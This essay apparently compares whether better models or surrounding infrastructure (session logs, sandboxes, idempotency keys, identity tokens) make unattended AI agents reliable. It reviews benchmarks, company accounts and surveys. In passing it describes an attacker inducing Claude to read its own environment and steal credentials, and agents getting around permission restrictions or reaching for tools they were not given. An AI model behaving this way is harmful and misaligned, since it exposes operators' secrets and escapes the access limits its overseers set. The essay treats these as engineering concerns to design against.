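These percentages are judgements about finished runs. Nobody ran the agents again with the controls in place or counted how often a judge would stop a run that was going well. No human checked Claude's annotations, although in the cases with a human label for the decisive mistake, Claude placed it within one step of that label 59% of the time. The collections date from 2025, so current models would probably avoid some of these errors. The sample contains no changes to outside systems, so it is poor evidence about double payments.

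A text search, which did not depend on Claude's judgement, found that a model provider's content filter had blocked a request and crashed the run in 26 of 58 complete records from one agent system. In 25 of these, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset nevertheless attributes each failure to an agent, usually one that had not made the blocked request. Statistics can therefore count infrastructure failures as mistakes by the model.

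### What a better model can prevent

Better models already handle many temporary faults. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) tested agents that created issues and reports in a real, isolated installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects, while the test software injected errors between the agent and GitLab. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 72 of 96 runs, and in 82 when the software gave it details of what had happened and advice on what to do next. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude completed every recoverable case that had a result, with or without this help.

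Advice can also lower an agent's success rate. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o mini's fell from 66% to 57% with advice. In the 20 runs where only the agent with advice failed, it gave up because of a rate limit that lasted one or five seconds. This may be because the advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked.

Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, seem to find the opposite about better models. Faults cut their agents' average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion. But most of the faults were permanent, and if a tool never works again and has no replacement, even an excellent model can only report the failure.

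The results of these experiments suggest the following division for the invoice agent:

| Failure | What the agent can find out | Could a better model prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank paid, but its reply got lost | The payment is on the bank's list | Yes, by checking before retrying |
| A service is briefly overloaded | The error says to try later | Yes, by waiting |
| The agent relies on a fact that its own records contradict | The contradiction is in its context | Often |
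| A payment without a key is still in transit | Nothing that distinguishes it from a lost request | Only by leaving the invoice for a person |
| The network delivers a payment without a key twice | Nothing, until it checks the account | No |
| Recovery software repeats a completed step | Nothing before the step runs again | No |
| Somebody has withdrawn a permission it needs | The service refuses the request | No, but it can stop and report the problem |

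Changing the tool can move a failure from one group to the other. If the bank offered a reliable way to check payments in transit, a good model could resolve the fourth case by itself. If the bank accepted keys and the harness always attached them, even a weak model could retry safely.

The company's gain from either change would depend on how often each fault occurs, which none of these studies measures. Suppose 0.1% of payments time out. At 40 payments a night, that is about 15 timeouts a year. If the bank has already paid each time and only the reply is missing, the stronger models' duplicate rate of 0.5% implies one double payment in about 14 years. If the payments are still in transit, the same models' duplicate rate of 56% implies about eight a year.

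## Builders' accounts: what was rebuilt, and what better models made unnecessary

Companies that run large numbers of agents have to handle crashes and manage credentials, which benchmarks leave out, and several have described what they rebuilt as a result. Their accounts give some idea of where engineers spent their time, which line counts and test scores don't measure. But each company describes its own decisions, usually without having tested an alternative, and many sell the infrastructure they describe.

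### Everything in one container

Managed Agents is an Anthropic service that runs the agent loop for other companies, which supply the task, tools and limits. In the first version, Anthropic put the session log, harness and sandbox in a single container, a packaged environment that holds a program and its files. This was the simplest way to start, because the agent could edit files directly and Anthropic didn't have to design connections between the parts.

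When a container failed, the session was lost. When one froze, engineers had to get it running again. They could follow a session only through its stream of events, where a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a failed container all looked the same. An engineer could open a command line inside the container to find out more, but the container often held customers' data, so in practice nobody could debug it.

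The container also held the credentials, next to the code Claude had written. An attacker only had to get Claude to read its own environment to steal the tokens, and could then use them to start new sessions without restrictions. The harness was also designed on the assumption that everything Claude worked on was in the container, so customers who wanted Claude to work on their private systems had to connect their network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

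A better model might have resisted the attacker, but it would have lost its session just as completely when the container died.

### The separated design

Anthropic moved the harness out of the container and stored the session log outside both. The parts now communicate through a handful of calls:

| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `execute(name, input)` | Runs a tool or a command in a sandbox and returns text |
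| `provision({resources})` | Creates a new sandbox from a standard recipe |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session |
| `getSession(id)` | Fetches that session's log |
| `getEvents()` | Reads a chosen stretch of the log |

With this design, a bad night for the invoice agent might go as follows:

1. At 02:00 the harness starts and calls the model. There is no sandbox yet.
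2. Invoice 9 is in an odd file format. Claude writes a program to read it, so the harness calls `provision` and then `execute`.
3. The sandbox crashes. The harness reports this to Claude as a failed tool call. Claude tries again, in a new sandbox.
4. During invoice 23, the machine running the harness fails. A new harness starts with `wake`, gets the log with `getSession`, and continues from the last event.

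In step 3, the model decides whether to retry, which is fine for reading a file but risky for making a payment. The agent's progress now survives a crash, but the company still needs idempotency keys.

Keeping the log separate also makes shortening the model's context less risky. If a summary leaves out why the agent set invoice 12 aside, the agent can reread that part of the log with `getEvents`. Anthropic put the code that selects the model's context in the harness because it couldn't predict what later models would need.

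Anthropic reports that the median time to first token, the wait between accepting work and producing the first piece of a reply, fell by roughly 60%. The 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%. Both fell because the model no longer waits for a container to start, and sessions that don't run code don't need one. AI Engineer's *Anthropic's Applied AI team on the Evolution of Agentic Surfaces* (2026), a write-up of a conference talk by two Anthropic engineers, points out that Anthropic gave no workload, absolute times or sample size.

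These figures matter to someone waiting at a screen, but nobody would notice if the invoice agent started ten seconds sooner, because it runs for 25 minutes while the office is empty. For unattended work, the number of sessions lost before and after the change would be better evidence, but Anthropic did not publish it.

OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) presents much the same design, a toolkit that separates the harness from the machines where the model's code runs. This keeps credentials away from that code and lets a run continue in a new container if the old one fails. Two competitors solving the same problems in the same way suggests that the problems are real and not peculiar to Anthropic's first attempt, though both companies have products to sell.

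### Stripe and Uber

Stripe, the payments company, runs unattended coding agents called minions. An engineer typically starts one from a Slack conversation, and it works alone until it has a pull request (a proposed code change) ready for review. Stripe's *Minions* reports that engineers merge more than 1,300 of these pull requests a week. A person reviews each one, but none contain human-written code. Stripe is not selling agent hosting here, so it has less reason than Anthropic to make the problem sound hard.

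Stripe already had much of the infrastructure. Minions run on "devboxes", cloud machines that Stripe built for human engineers long before coding agents existed. It keeps a pool of them warmed up so one is ready within ten seconds. Devboxes can't reach customer data or live services, which is why Stripe lets minions act without asking for permission.

Stripe built a new harness by adapting a copy of Goose to work without anybody watching. Its engineers then wrote "blueprints", which hard-code some steps and leave others to the model. The model decides how to make a change or repair a failed test, while ordinary code runs the style checks and submits the result. After at most two rounds of the full automated tests, a person takes over, even if some tests still fail.

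Blueprints set the order of steps, so they are part of the core pipeline, and a good deal of Stripe's new work therefore went into task logic, on top of infrastructure it already owned. Stripe believes that confining the model to defined steps makes the system more reliable, but it gives no figures for this or for how many runs engineers throw away. The invoice company could copy the blueprints more easily than the devboxes, because devboxes are cut off from live systems, which its agent needs to reach to make payments.

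Uber had to rebuild part of its login system because its systems could identify people and programs, but not a program acting for a person through other programs. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks an agent to investigate an alarm. That agent passes the task to a second, which finds that the alarm is set wrongly and asks a third to change the setting. The resulting pull request names the third agent and contains nothing that identifies the engineer.

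Agents at Uber now get a new token for each call to another agent or to the gateway that controls access to tools. The token works for a single destination, expires within minutes, and lists every participant in the chain, starting with the engineer. The gateway checks it before any tool runs. Only an agent's own software can match a new call to the earlier request it belongs to, so Mathew and colleagues dropped their first idea, a proxy between agents, and built the token exchange into the toolkit that Uber's developers use to write agents. Thousands of agents use it, and 99% of token requests take less than 40 milliseconds. Uber is still converting agents that predate it.

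None of this makes up for a weak model. If all three agents had been perfect, the engineer's name would still have been missing.

Uber also had to control costs. It used up its IT budget in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026). *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) reports that weekly agent requests grew 9.4-fold between February and August, while total spending has been fairly stable since April. The cost of 1,000 requests to a single model that Uber tracked throughout fell by 34% from its peak.

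Much of the saving came from changes to the harness. When more than 100 tools were installed, their descriptions added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens to the start of a session, and the software sent them again on every turn. Agents now look up a tool when they need it.

Uber also changed how long the provider keeps a cached copy of an agent's context. Storing it for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, storing it for an hour costs twice the normal price, and reading a stored copy costs a tenth. If an engineer steps away for ten minutes, the five-minute option requires storing the same text twice, which costs 2.5 times the normal price. The one-hour option requires storing it once and reading it once, which costs 2.1 times. The invoice agent should use the five-minute option because it never pauses for ten minutes.

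Changing models also helped. Uber tests its automated agents on benchmarks built from their own past work and moves each one to whichever model gives the best results for the money. For its code reviewer, a new model was more accurate and much cheaper.

There is less evidence that the changes to the harness made agents more successful. Medisetty describes the same model trying to answer one question with and without a searchable map of Uber's code and data. The model found the right table in 38 seconds with the map, but without it searched for 20 minutes and wrongly concluded that nobody could query the data. The difference is striking, but this is a single example chosen by the company that built the map.

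### A million lines without a programmer

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at the company that banned writing code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, had Codex write about a million lines in five months for a product with hundreds of internal users. Single runs often lasted more than six hours, many of them while the engineers slept.

Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo attributes to an underspecified environment rather than a lack of ability in Codex. The engineers made it possible for Codex to start its own copy of the product, operate it through a browser and read its logs. They also tried putting all their instructions in one large file, but it crowded the task out of the context and soon went out of date, so they replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that points to other documents.

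Codex also copied bad patterns it found elsewhere in the code. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up. It then wrote its standards down as rules, and agents now regularly look for violations and propose fixes. A person can review most of the fixes in under a minute.

The team's rule against repairing code by hand made its diagnosis almost inevitable. Engineers had to respond to every failure by changing something around the model, even when a better model would have avoided the failure. Lopopolo acknowledges not knowing how the system will change as models improve.

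### Work that came before the agents

A new human colleague would also need the documents and code standards in OpenAI's project, so they are not agent infrastructure in the usual sense. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, found similar groundwork behind agents at banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers. Getting an agent into production often depended on earlier work to clean up data, document processes and improve internal software, much of it done well before the current AI boom.

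The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years merging customer records and replacing scattered systems before it launched an agent to answer fans' questions. HEMA, a Dutch retailer, built its assistant on a catalogue of internal services that it had maintained for years. Technology companies also used earlier work. Uber's agents rely on six years of improvements to shared code repositories and build tools, according to AI Engineer (2026), and Stripe already had its devboxes.

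This groundwork complicates the comparison between infrastructure and model because it is part of neither. The invoice company may have the same supplier on file under three spellings, or an unwritten custom of accepting deliveries that are two boxes short. Durable execution won't fix the supplier file, and a better model can't apply the custom unless someone writes it down.

Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. The review also covers agents that reached production, so it can't show how many companies did the same groundwork and failed anyway. Wood Mackenzie, a research company, found that 88% of its AI prototypes had never reached widespread use, and it built a shared platform for developing and running agents. The lack of a platform may explain many of those failures, but some of the prototypes probably weren't very useful.

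Lorica adds that AI can increasingly help with the groundwork. Lovelace, a company that matches records across systems, reports cutting some data preparation from months to days.

### The case that harness work is temporary

Sceptics can point to harness code that builders wrote for one model and found unhelpful with the next. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish when its context was nearly full, even though it still had room to work. Its engineers called this "context anxiety" and added context resets to the harness to keep the model going. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, so the resets were no longer useful. According to AI Engineer, they also slowed the agent down and sometimes discarded context it should have kept.

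The best-known example comes from Vercel, which hosts websites and now agents. Its internal agent d0 turns employees' questions into database queries. The first version had 17 tools for jobs such as finding tables, planning a query and checking its syntax, because the team expected the model to get lost without them. *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools* (Qu) describes how the team replaced them with two, one that runs shell commands and one that runs database queries. The model itself now reads the files that describe the data. The success rate rose from 80% to 100%, the average time per answer fell from 275 seconds to 77, and token use fell by 37%.

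The success rates come from five test questions, so the improvement is one more correct answer. An agent that is right 80% of the time would get all five right about a third of the time. The step counts also appear inconsistent. The old version reportedly averaged about 12 steps per question, or about 60 for all five, but the question it failed took 100 steps on its own. The gain in speed is probably real because it is so large, but its exact size is doubtful.

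It is also unclear whether a better model contributed to the improvement. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) suggests that the old version may have used an earlier model, which would explain part of it. But Qu's code specifies Claude Opus 4.5 for both versions. If that's accurate, only the harness changed, and this is an example of the harness affecting the result. Sceptics can still conclude that a capable model may do better with fewer tools.

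Qu also writes that the team had spent more time maintaining the infrastructure around the agent than improving the agent itself. This fits the claim that infrastructure takes most of the work, but much of that work turned out to be unnecessary. METR's finding that Claude Code did no better than a plain loop also suggests that some infrastructure is unnecessary.

Fewer tools are not always enough. Qu says the change worked because Vercel had already documented its data well, and warns that a company with messy data would only get wrong queries faster. A shell isn't always the best tool either. In *Testing bash vs SQL*, an agent that could only run database queries answered every question about structured data correctly.

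Vercel's new d0 still runs its commands in a sandbox and sends its requests through a gateway that records them. If anything, it needs the sandbox more, since it can now run any command. In 2026 Vercel released a framework called eve, which has durable execution, approvals, traces and schedules built in. Vercel's *Introducing eve* explains that each of its teams had been rebuilding the same code for storing state, handling credentials and keeping logs. d0 now answers more than 30,000 questions a month, and each query runs with the permissions of the person who asked. Vercel makes money from hosting such agents, but its engineers evidently removed code that did the model's reasoning for it and kept or added code for isolation, permissions, state and logging.

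### What an excellent accountant would still need

One way to tell these kinds of code apart is to imagine that the invoice company gave the job to an excellent accountant. The company wouldn't need a procedure to stop her from going home early. But she would still have her own login, a spending limit and a record of what she had paid, so that a colleague could take over if she fell ill. Companies had these things long before language models, and they don't imply doubt about her ability.

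The same test can be applied to the parts of an agent:

| Part | Why it is there | What a better model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | One model stopped too early | Makes them useless |
| Special tools for finding data | The team feared the model would get lost | Makes many of them unnecessary |
| Shortening the context | The window has a limit, and long inputs cost money | May remove the first reason but not the second |
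| Tests and reconciliation | Anyone can make a mistake | They find fewer errors |
| Idempotency keys | Networks lose, delay and repeat requests | Helps with lost replies, not with repeated requests |
| Session log | Machines fail | Nothing |
| Separate identity and audit trail | Somebody has to answer for each payment | Nothing |

Some parts outlast their original purpose. Uber shortens the context when it reaches 400,000 tokens, even for models that accept a million, partly to save money. A company may first require approval for large payments to guard against the model's mistakes, then keep the requirement because it wants a named person to be responsible.

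Sceptics could reply that tests and approvals, at least, will become less strict as models prove reliable, and that seems likely for many tasks. A company reviews a new employee's work more closely than a veteran's, and could review fewer of the agent's matches after a year without errors. But companies also separate duties among veterans, because fraud and mistakes happen at every level of skill.

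Better models can also create a need for new infrastructure. Anthropic began with one container partly because earlier models couldn't handle several working environments at once. Newer models could, but then a crash in that container lost the state of every environment the agent was using. At Uber, a growing share of sessions involve helper agents because newer models are better at directing them, and each handoff is another place to lose track of who asked for what. An agent that works for eight hours instead of one is more likely to be running when a server fails.

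A stronger objection is that better models may make the work easy, even if it still has to be done. In OpenAI's project, Codex wrote the release tools and monitoring dashboards as well as the product. If agents can write their own infrastructure, a company might need as much of it as before but spend far less time on it, though someone would still have to decide what the agent may pay without asking.

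### When the obstacle is for sale

Most companies will not build what Uber built. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* observes that Uber's system took an engineering organization most enterprises will never have. Okta has a commercial interest in saying this, since it sells identity systems, but the observation is hard to dispute. Two engineers at the invoice company could not run their own token service and also keep the agent working.

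Hosted platforms offer to take over much of this. With Anthropic's Managed Agents, the invoice company would get a session log, sandboxes, a vault for credentials and a screen for inspecting past runs. Anthropic promises a launch in "days rather than months". It reports that the Japanese company Rakuten deployed specialist agents within about a week each, and that a single engineer at Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, built an agent in weeks instead of months. Other companies offer similar services. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* distinguishes running the harness in one's own application from using one that OpenAI manages. Restate, which sells durable execution, writes in *Resilient serverless agents* that "the challenge isn't building agents anymore", which is the idea behind these products.

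These time savings are hard to check. Vercel's d0 took months of work according to Qu, but ZenML's *Building and Operating Production AI Agents at Scale* summarizes a Vercel account in which one engineer built it in weeks, using 20% of their time. The shorter figure probably refers to the rebuilt version, which Vercel started with documented data and knowledge of which tools to leave out. Customers will also build their second agent faster than their first on any platform.

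Notion, which makes software for documents and team projects, completely rebuilt its agent infrastructure four or five times between 2022 and 2026 before releasing its Custom Agents, according to ZenML. Anthropic now lists Custom Agents among the agents that run on its service. If a software company with years of practice building this infrastructure prefers to buy at least part of it, a smaller company probably should too.

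The customer still has to do some of the work. No platform can make the invoice company's bank accept idempotency keys, determine that $5,000 is the right limit, or identify which of three supplier records is current. The manager still has to read the morning list, and the company still needs its 500 past invoices with known outcomes to test a new version.

Buying also brings problems of its own:

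- **Control over data.** OpenAI warns that hosted agent services restrict where agents run and how they reach sensitive data. Anthropic lets customers run the sandbox in their own cloud and connect to private tools, but its own servers still run the loop. Whatever the model needs to read from an invoice still goes to Anthropic.
- **Unwanted changes.** Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, complains that Claude Code's instructions and tools changed with every release, which altered the model's behaviour and broke working routines. Anthropic presents the same thing as a benefit, because the harness improves along with the model. For an agent that pays suppliers at night, it is another release to test.
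- **Dependence on one supplier.** Uber can move an agent to a cheaper model because its harness works with models from several companies. That would be harder for a company whose agent, logs and credentials are all with one model maker. There is some reason to stay, however. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI engineer who explains that OpenAI trains its Codex models with the Codex harness, so they may do worse in another one.

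If hosted platforms work as advertised, infrastructure will take up less of each customer's time, but it won't necessarily cause fewer of the failures. A company that buys its session log and scheduler still depends on both, and when they fail it has to wait for the provider to repair them.

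## Surveys and usage data: what practitioners name as the obstacle

Few companies publish how they rebuilt their agents, but many engineers answer surveys or complain on forums. *The Pilot-to-Production Death March* (2026), a newsletter issue from May, quotes six Reddit posts from five communities and concludes that their writers all think the software around the model now holds agents back more than the model does.

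Two of the posters clearly see infrastructure as the obstacle. A user called Antoneose blames "the infrastructure mess around it" and lists memory, connectors, permissions and audit logs. A former chief product officer worked out what it would take to let customers' agents use the company's software, found that it amounted to "a whole second stack", and quit to start a company that builds one.

The other posts fit less well. A system administrator complains that agents inherit the hallucinations of the models inside them, and another user can't find a convincing use for agents. A third user's agent makes one slightly wrong tool call and is inventing a solution by step four. That sounds more like a model error, though the same agent also tried to use tools it shouldn't have had. The last poster went to a conference where nearly every booth sold a fix for agents that had broken in production,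 and thought a knowledgeable person could build much of what was on sale in days or weeks.

The newsletter acknowledges that people with failing agents post more than people whose agents work. The posts show that some practitioners hold this view, but they aren't evidence of how many do or whether they are right.

### Teams with agents in use

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked the question more systematically. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. They based their main results on the 86 responses about agents in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so the number of answers behind each result is often much smaller than 86:

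| Finding | Result | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked "core technical performance" first | 38% | 29 |
| Agent runs at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 |
| Team built its own agent software, without an outside framework | 17 teams | 20 interviews |

The step limit matters most for the claim about infrastructure. The invoice agent takes 200 steps a night with nobody present, so it would be unusual in this sample. If each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, a 10-step run finishes cleanly 95% of the time, compared with 37% for a 200-step run. If a person checks the result of the short run, a crash means losing a few minutes and restarting. These teams needed session logs and durable execution much less than a company that runs an agent unattended all night, so they had less reason to complain about lacking them.

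The limits have probably loosened since 2025, at least for coding. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analysed usage of OpenAI's Codex in the first half of 2026 and found a nearly tenfold rise in the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours.

The teams that built their own software gave three reasons: they needed to connect the agent to company systems that frameworks didn't support, company policy ruled out some outside libraries, and the basic loop was easy to write. The last reason, like the source code of the large coding agents, supports the idea that the loop is the easy part. But the interviewed teams, most of them at large, established companies, may not be typical, since 61% of the survey respondents who answered a similar question did use a framework.

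Switching to a newer model, even a more capable one, could also break an agent, so one team ran old models alongside new ones. *State of AI Engineering*, a 2026 analysis of customer data by the monitoring company Datadog, found that 22% of the organizations still used GPT-4o in March 2026, about the same share as used the much newer GPT-5.4. Some of the GPT-4o users were probably avoiding breakage, and others may not have got round to switching.

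### Reliability as the problem and system design as the remedy

Respondents to the survey by Pan and colleagues most often put the category covering reliability first among their problems, and the paper calls reliability the top challenge. Respondents didn't name infrastructure as their main problem, but the paper concludes that teams achieve reliability through the design of the whole system rather than through better models or training methods.

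The two findings are compatible because infrastructure is one way to make an agent reliable. If the invoice agent pays Hartley Services instead of Hartley Supplies, its owners will call it unreliable, whether they respond by switching to a more careful model, rewriting the prompt, or adding a program that compares account numbers.

Many of the teams reduced the damage an unreliable agent could do. In the interviews:

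- Six teams gave the agent read-only access. One such agent investigates outages and writes a report with a proposed fix, but an engineer carries it out.
- Three ran the agent in a sandbox or a simulated copy of their systems. One agent moves old code to a new software version there, and the team merges the code only after it passes automatic checks.
- One put wrapper interfaces around its production tools, so the agent could call only a limited set of functions and couldn't see how the systems behind them worked.
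- One gave the agent the same access rights as its user. The team found this hard to enforce, because agents could get around the restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

With read-only access, the invoice agent would prepare 40 payments and an accountant would send them. The agent could no longer pay anyone twice, but the company would lose much of the benefit of running it at night.

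These constraints are infrastructure. But 16 of the 20 interviewed teams also set the agent's sequence of tasks in advance, which is part of the core pipeline. An insurance agent, for example, always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and has freedom only within each step. "System design" therefore includes a good deal of task logic, so infrastructure deserves only part of the credit in this finding.

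The teams also had little opportunity to improve the model. Seventeen of the 20 rented closed models, typically after trying the strongest ones they could get, and 14 did no further training. If a team already has the best model available, all its remaining work will be on something else, but that doesn't mean the model matters less to the result. The same team might have no usable agent with a model from two years earlier.

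The interviews show what went wrong better than the survey ranking does, because interviewees didn't have to choose from a list. Pan and colleagues found three recurring problems, and some teams had more than one. Seven teams lacked adequate tests and had to rely on experts while they built their own. Five had agents that made more mistakes as tasks became more complex. Five had to limit what the agent did, or where they used it, because of older systems and their security rules. The mistakes on complex tasks are mostly a model problem and the limits on use are mostly an infrastructure problem, so by this rough count the two kinds of problem affected the same number of teams.

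None of the three involves a missed start, a crash or a repeated payment. That may be because such failures are rare, or because short runs with a person at the end make them harmless. The sample also includes only agents that reached a pilot or production, so a team that gave up because it couldn't get credentials for its agent would not appear.

### What the answer options allow

The 38% in the ranking represents 11 of the 29 people who answered, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 56%. Five people (17%) put compliance and user trust first, and one (3%) chose transparency and governance. The remaining 12 chose either data and model integrity or system integration and validation.

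Respondents were asked to sort these categories by how important they were for development and deployment, but Pan and colleagues report the answers as a ranking of challenges. The invoice company, for example, might consider privacy extremely important and have no difficulty with it.

Respondents also couldn't choose "the model" or "the infrastructure" as an answer. The category "core technical performance" combines reliability with scalability, response time and computing resources, so it would include both a wrong match and a crashed server. A bank's outdated payment interface would fall under system integration, and a payment that nobody can trace to a person would fall under governance. The survey therefore can't show whether infrastructure is the main obstacle.

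LangChain, which makes agent frameworks and sells monitoring and testing tools, collected 1,340 responses for its *State of Agent Engineering* survey in late November and early December 2025. Quality was the most common barrier to production, at 32%, followed by latency at 20%. LangChain defines quality as accuracy, relevance, consistency, and keeping to the right tone and company policy. Quality in this sense depends more directly on the model than anything in Pan and colleagues' list. In write-in answers, respondents at organizations with more than 10,000 employees mentioned hallucinations, inconsistent output, and difficulty managing context.

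Among companies with at least 2,000 employees, security came second, at 24.9%. Large companies presumably have more systems an agent could damage and more staff responsible for security. Latency is a big concern in customer service, the most common use in LangChain's survey, because a customer is waiting. Pan and colleagues asked instead how problematic the gap was between an agent's actual response time and its target. Only 15% of respondents said that the gap blocked deployment or would be their top priority after deployment.

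LangChain also found that 89% of organizations had some way of observing what their agents did, while 52% tested them on prepared cases. If nearly everybody already has monitoring, few people will name it as their main obstacle, even if they couldn't operate without it. A survey of current obstacles is therefore weak evidence of which parts are necessary or how long they took to put in place.

VentureBeat, a technology news site that doesn't sell agent infrastructure, surveyed 132 technology leaders in May 2026, all at organizations with at least 100 employees. According to The Executive Brief's *Enterprises aren't failing models*, 77% spend engineering time on "runtime plumbing". This supports the claim that infrastructure takes a lot of work, but the figure is a share of respondents, not of hours. An equally high share might have said they spend time on prompts.

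VentureBeat's respondents also reported failures in how agents keep track of their work. The most prominent were cost and hallucination, with 24% citing hallucinations that carry over silently from one step to the next. VentureBeat counted these hallucinations as state failures because it asked about state, but LangChain would probably have counted them under quality.

Surveys by vendors show the effect more starkly. DataRobot, which sells a platform for running agents, asked 413 practitioners and leaders in regulated industries about barriers to agents that must almost never fail. *The Unmet AI Needs Survey 2026* (DataRobot, 2026) lists security risks (73%), integration with older systems (56%), high costs (43%), handoffs between agents and people (38%), distrust (38%) and regulation (36%), but not wrong answers from the model.

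In Inngest's *What are the most confident teams using to build AI* (2026), observability is the top unsolved problem. Inngest sells durable execution, and its categories include agent state and durability, scale and cost, and fragmented tools. The table shows where each survey would probably count the same mistake, a wrong match by the invoice agent:

| Survey | Leading answer | Where a wrong match would count |
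|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Core technical performance | With scalability, speed and computing resources |
| LangChain | Quality | Quality |
| VentureBeat, on state failures | Cost and hallucination | A state failure, if the error carries over to later steps |
| DataRobot | Security risks | Nowhere, except perhaps as distrust |
| Inngest | Observability | Output quality, or observability if nobody can explain it |

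Which obstacle ranks first in a survey can depend on how the survey groups the answers. Suppose 40 of 100 teams struggle mainly with wrong answers, and 15 each with security, integration, monitoring and stored state. Wrong answers rank first if the survey lists all five separately, but if it combines the last four as "infrastructure", infrastructure leads by 60 to 40. LangChain's 32% for quality is therefore consistent with most respondents having some kind of infrastructure problem.

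In a fairer survey, teams would describe their last serious delay in their own words and say how many days it lasted, and people who don't know the purpose of the study would classify the descriptions. None of these surveys did that.

### Rate limits in Datadog's data

Datadog's report counts failed model calls in the systems of more than a thousand customers, so it doesn't rely on opinions. In February 2026, 5% of calls returned an error, and 60% of those errors came from rate limits. In March, the error rate was 2%, and rate limits caused nearly 8.4 million errors, almost a third of the total.

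Rate-limit errors fell from 3% of all calls to about 0.6% in a month, while other errors fell only from 2% to about 1.4%. The 60% share of errors due to rate limits is therefore a poor guide to what is normal. It probably depends a lot on how much capacity providers have that month and how heavily customers use it.

The invoice agent makes 200 model calls a night, so at February's rate it would get about six refusals per run. If one refusal ended the run and refusals were independent, the agent would finish on about one night in 440. At March's rate it would finish on about 30% of nights. In practice refusals come in bursts, so the agent would finish more often than these figures suggest, but some nights would have many refusals.

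For a single agent, the simple remedy is for the harness to wait a little longer after each refusal before trying again. Repeating a model call is also safe, unlike repeating a payment, because the worst outcome is paying for the same tokens twice. But if a company's many agents share one quota and all retry at once, the retries add to the load and can prolong the problem. Datadog therefore recommends queues, spare capacity and a cap on calls per run.

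A better model wouldn't raise the rate limit, so these failures do come from infrastructure. But Datadog's percentages measure failed requests, not failed tasks. When the harness retries successfully, the task may only be briefly delayed. And when the model picks the wrong Hartley, the call returns normally and Datadog counts it as a success. The data can't show whether rate limits cause more failed tasks than the model's mistakes do.

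Datadog's data is a reason for some caution about the surveys. Datadog found frameworks in use at almost 18% of organizations at the start of 2026, far below the 61% in the survey by Pan and colleagues. The two groups differ, and Datadog can only detect frameworks in services that its software monitors. Still, people who attend agent conferences and fill in a 47-question survey about agents are probably not typical of people at companies that use language models.

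### OpenAI's research agents

Another kind of evidence is how often agents succeed at real work over time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the coding agents that its own researchers use. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March | Completed without help, October |
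|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months, on work that people wanted done. Better models are one possible explanation. OpenAI released several during the period, and its researchers may get new models before the public does. Willison (2026) noticed that daily spending on agents per researcher began rising sharply in late July, from roughly $150 to about $600 by late August, and guessed that employees had gained access in late July to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

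But the software around the models changed in the same months. In an earlier post from September, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) described its methods and noted that the tools and systems its researchers rely on were "evolving rapidly". In July it temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. Users were learning too. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users had adopted skills, which are reusable instructions for complicated jobs, and that more than 10% managed at least three agents at once at some point each week.

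The published figures fill only two of the four cells needed to separate the model from everything around it:

| | March's tools | October's tools |
|---|---|---|
| March's model | 23% | Unknown |
| October's model | Unknown | 46% |

Suppose October's model would have completed 40% of the tasks with March's tools, and March's model would have done the same with October's tools. Then either change alone would have brought 17 of the 23 points. This could happen, for example, if either a smarter model or a clearer error message is enough to get past the same obstacle.

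The tasks also changed, as The Rundown AI points out. Researchers may have become better at choosing work that agents can do. The effect could be large, because success varies greatly by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from 20% of the tasks to 60%, average success would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the model or the tools. Monitoring was in fact one of the uses that grew most between January and August. Grouping tasks by the time they take only partly corrects for this, since an easy task and a hard one can both take three hours.

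The researchers also used far more computing power. Median daily usage, at list prices, rose from over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Some of the improvement may come from letting agents work longer or make more attempts, which a company with a smaller budget couldn't copy.

The success rates are estimates. In the September analysis, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each task had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. If failures were harder to recognize than successes, the rates would be too high. A change in how often failures went unrecognized could also look like progress.

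These agents also had people nearby. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. A researcher who notices at 11:00 that an agent is stuck can correct it by 11:05, while the invoice agent would have to wait until morning for help.

OpenAI could fill the empty cells by running both models, with both sets of tools, on a fixed set of March's tasks. Even then, the result for October's model with March's tools might be misleadingly low, because OpenAI trains its Codex models to work with the current harness.

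## Incident reports: what failed when agents did damage

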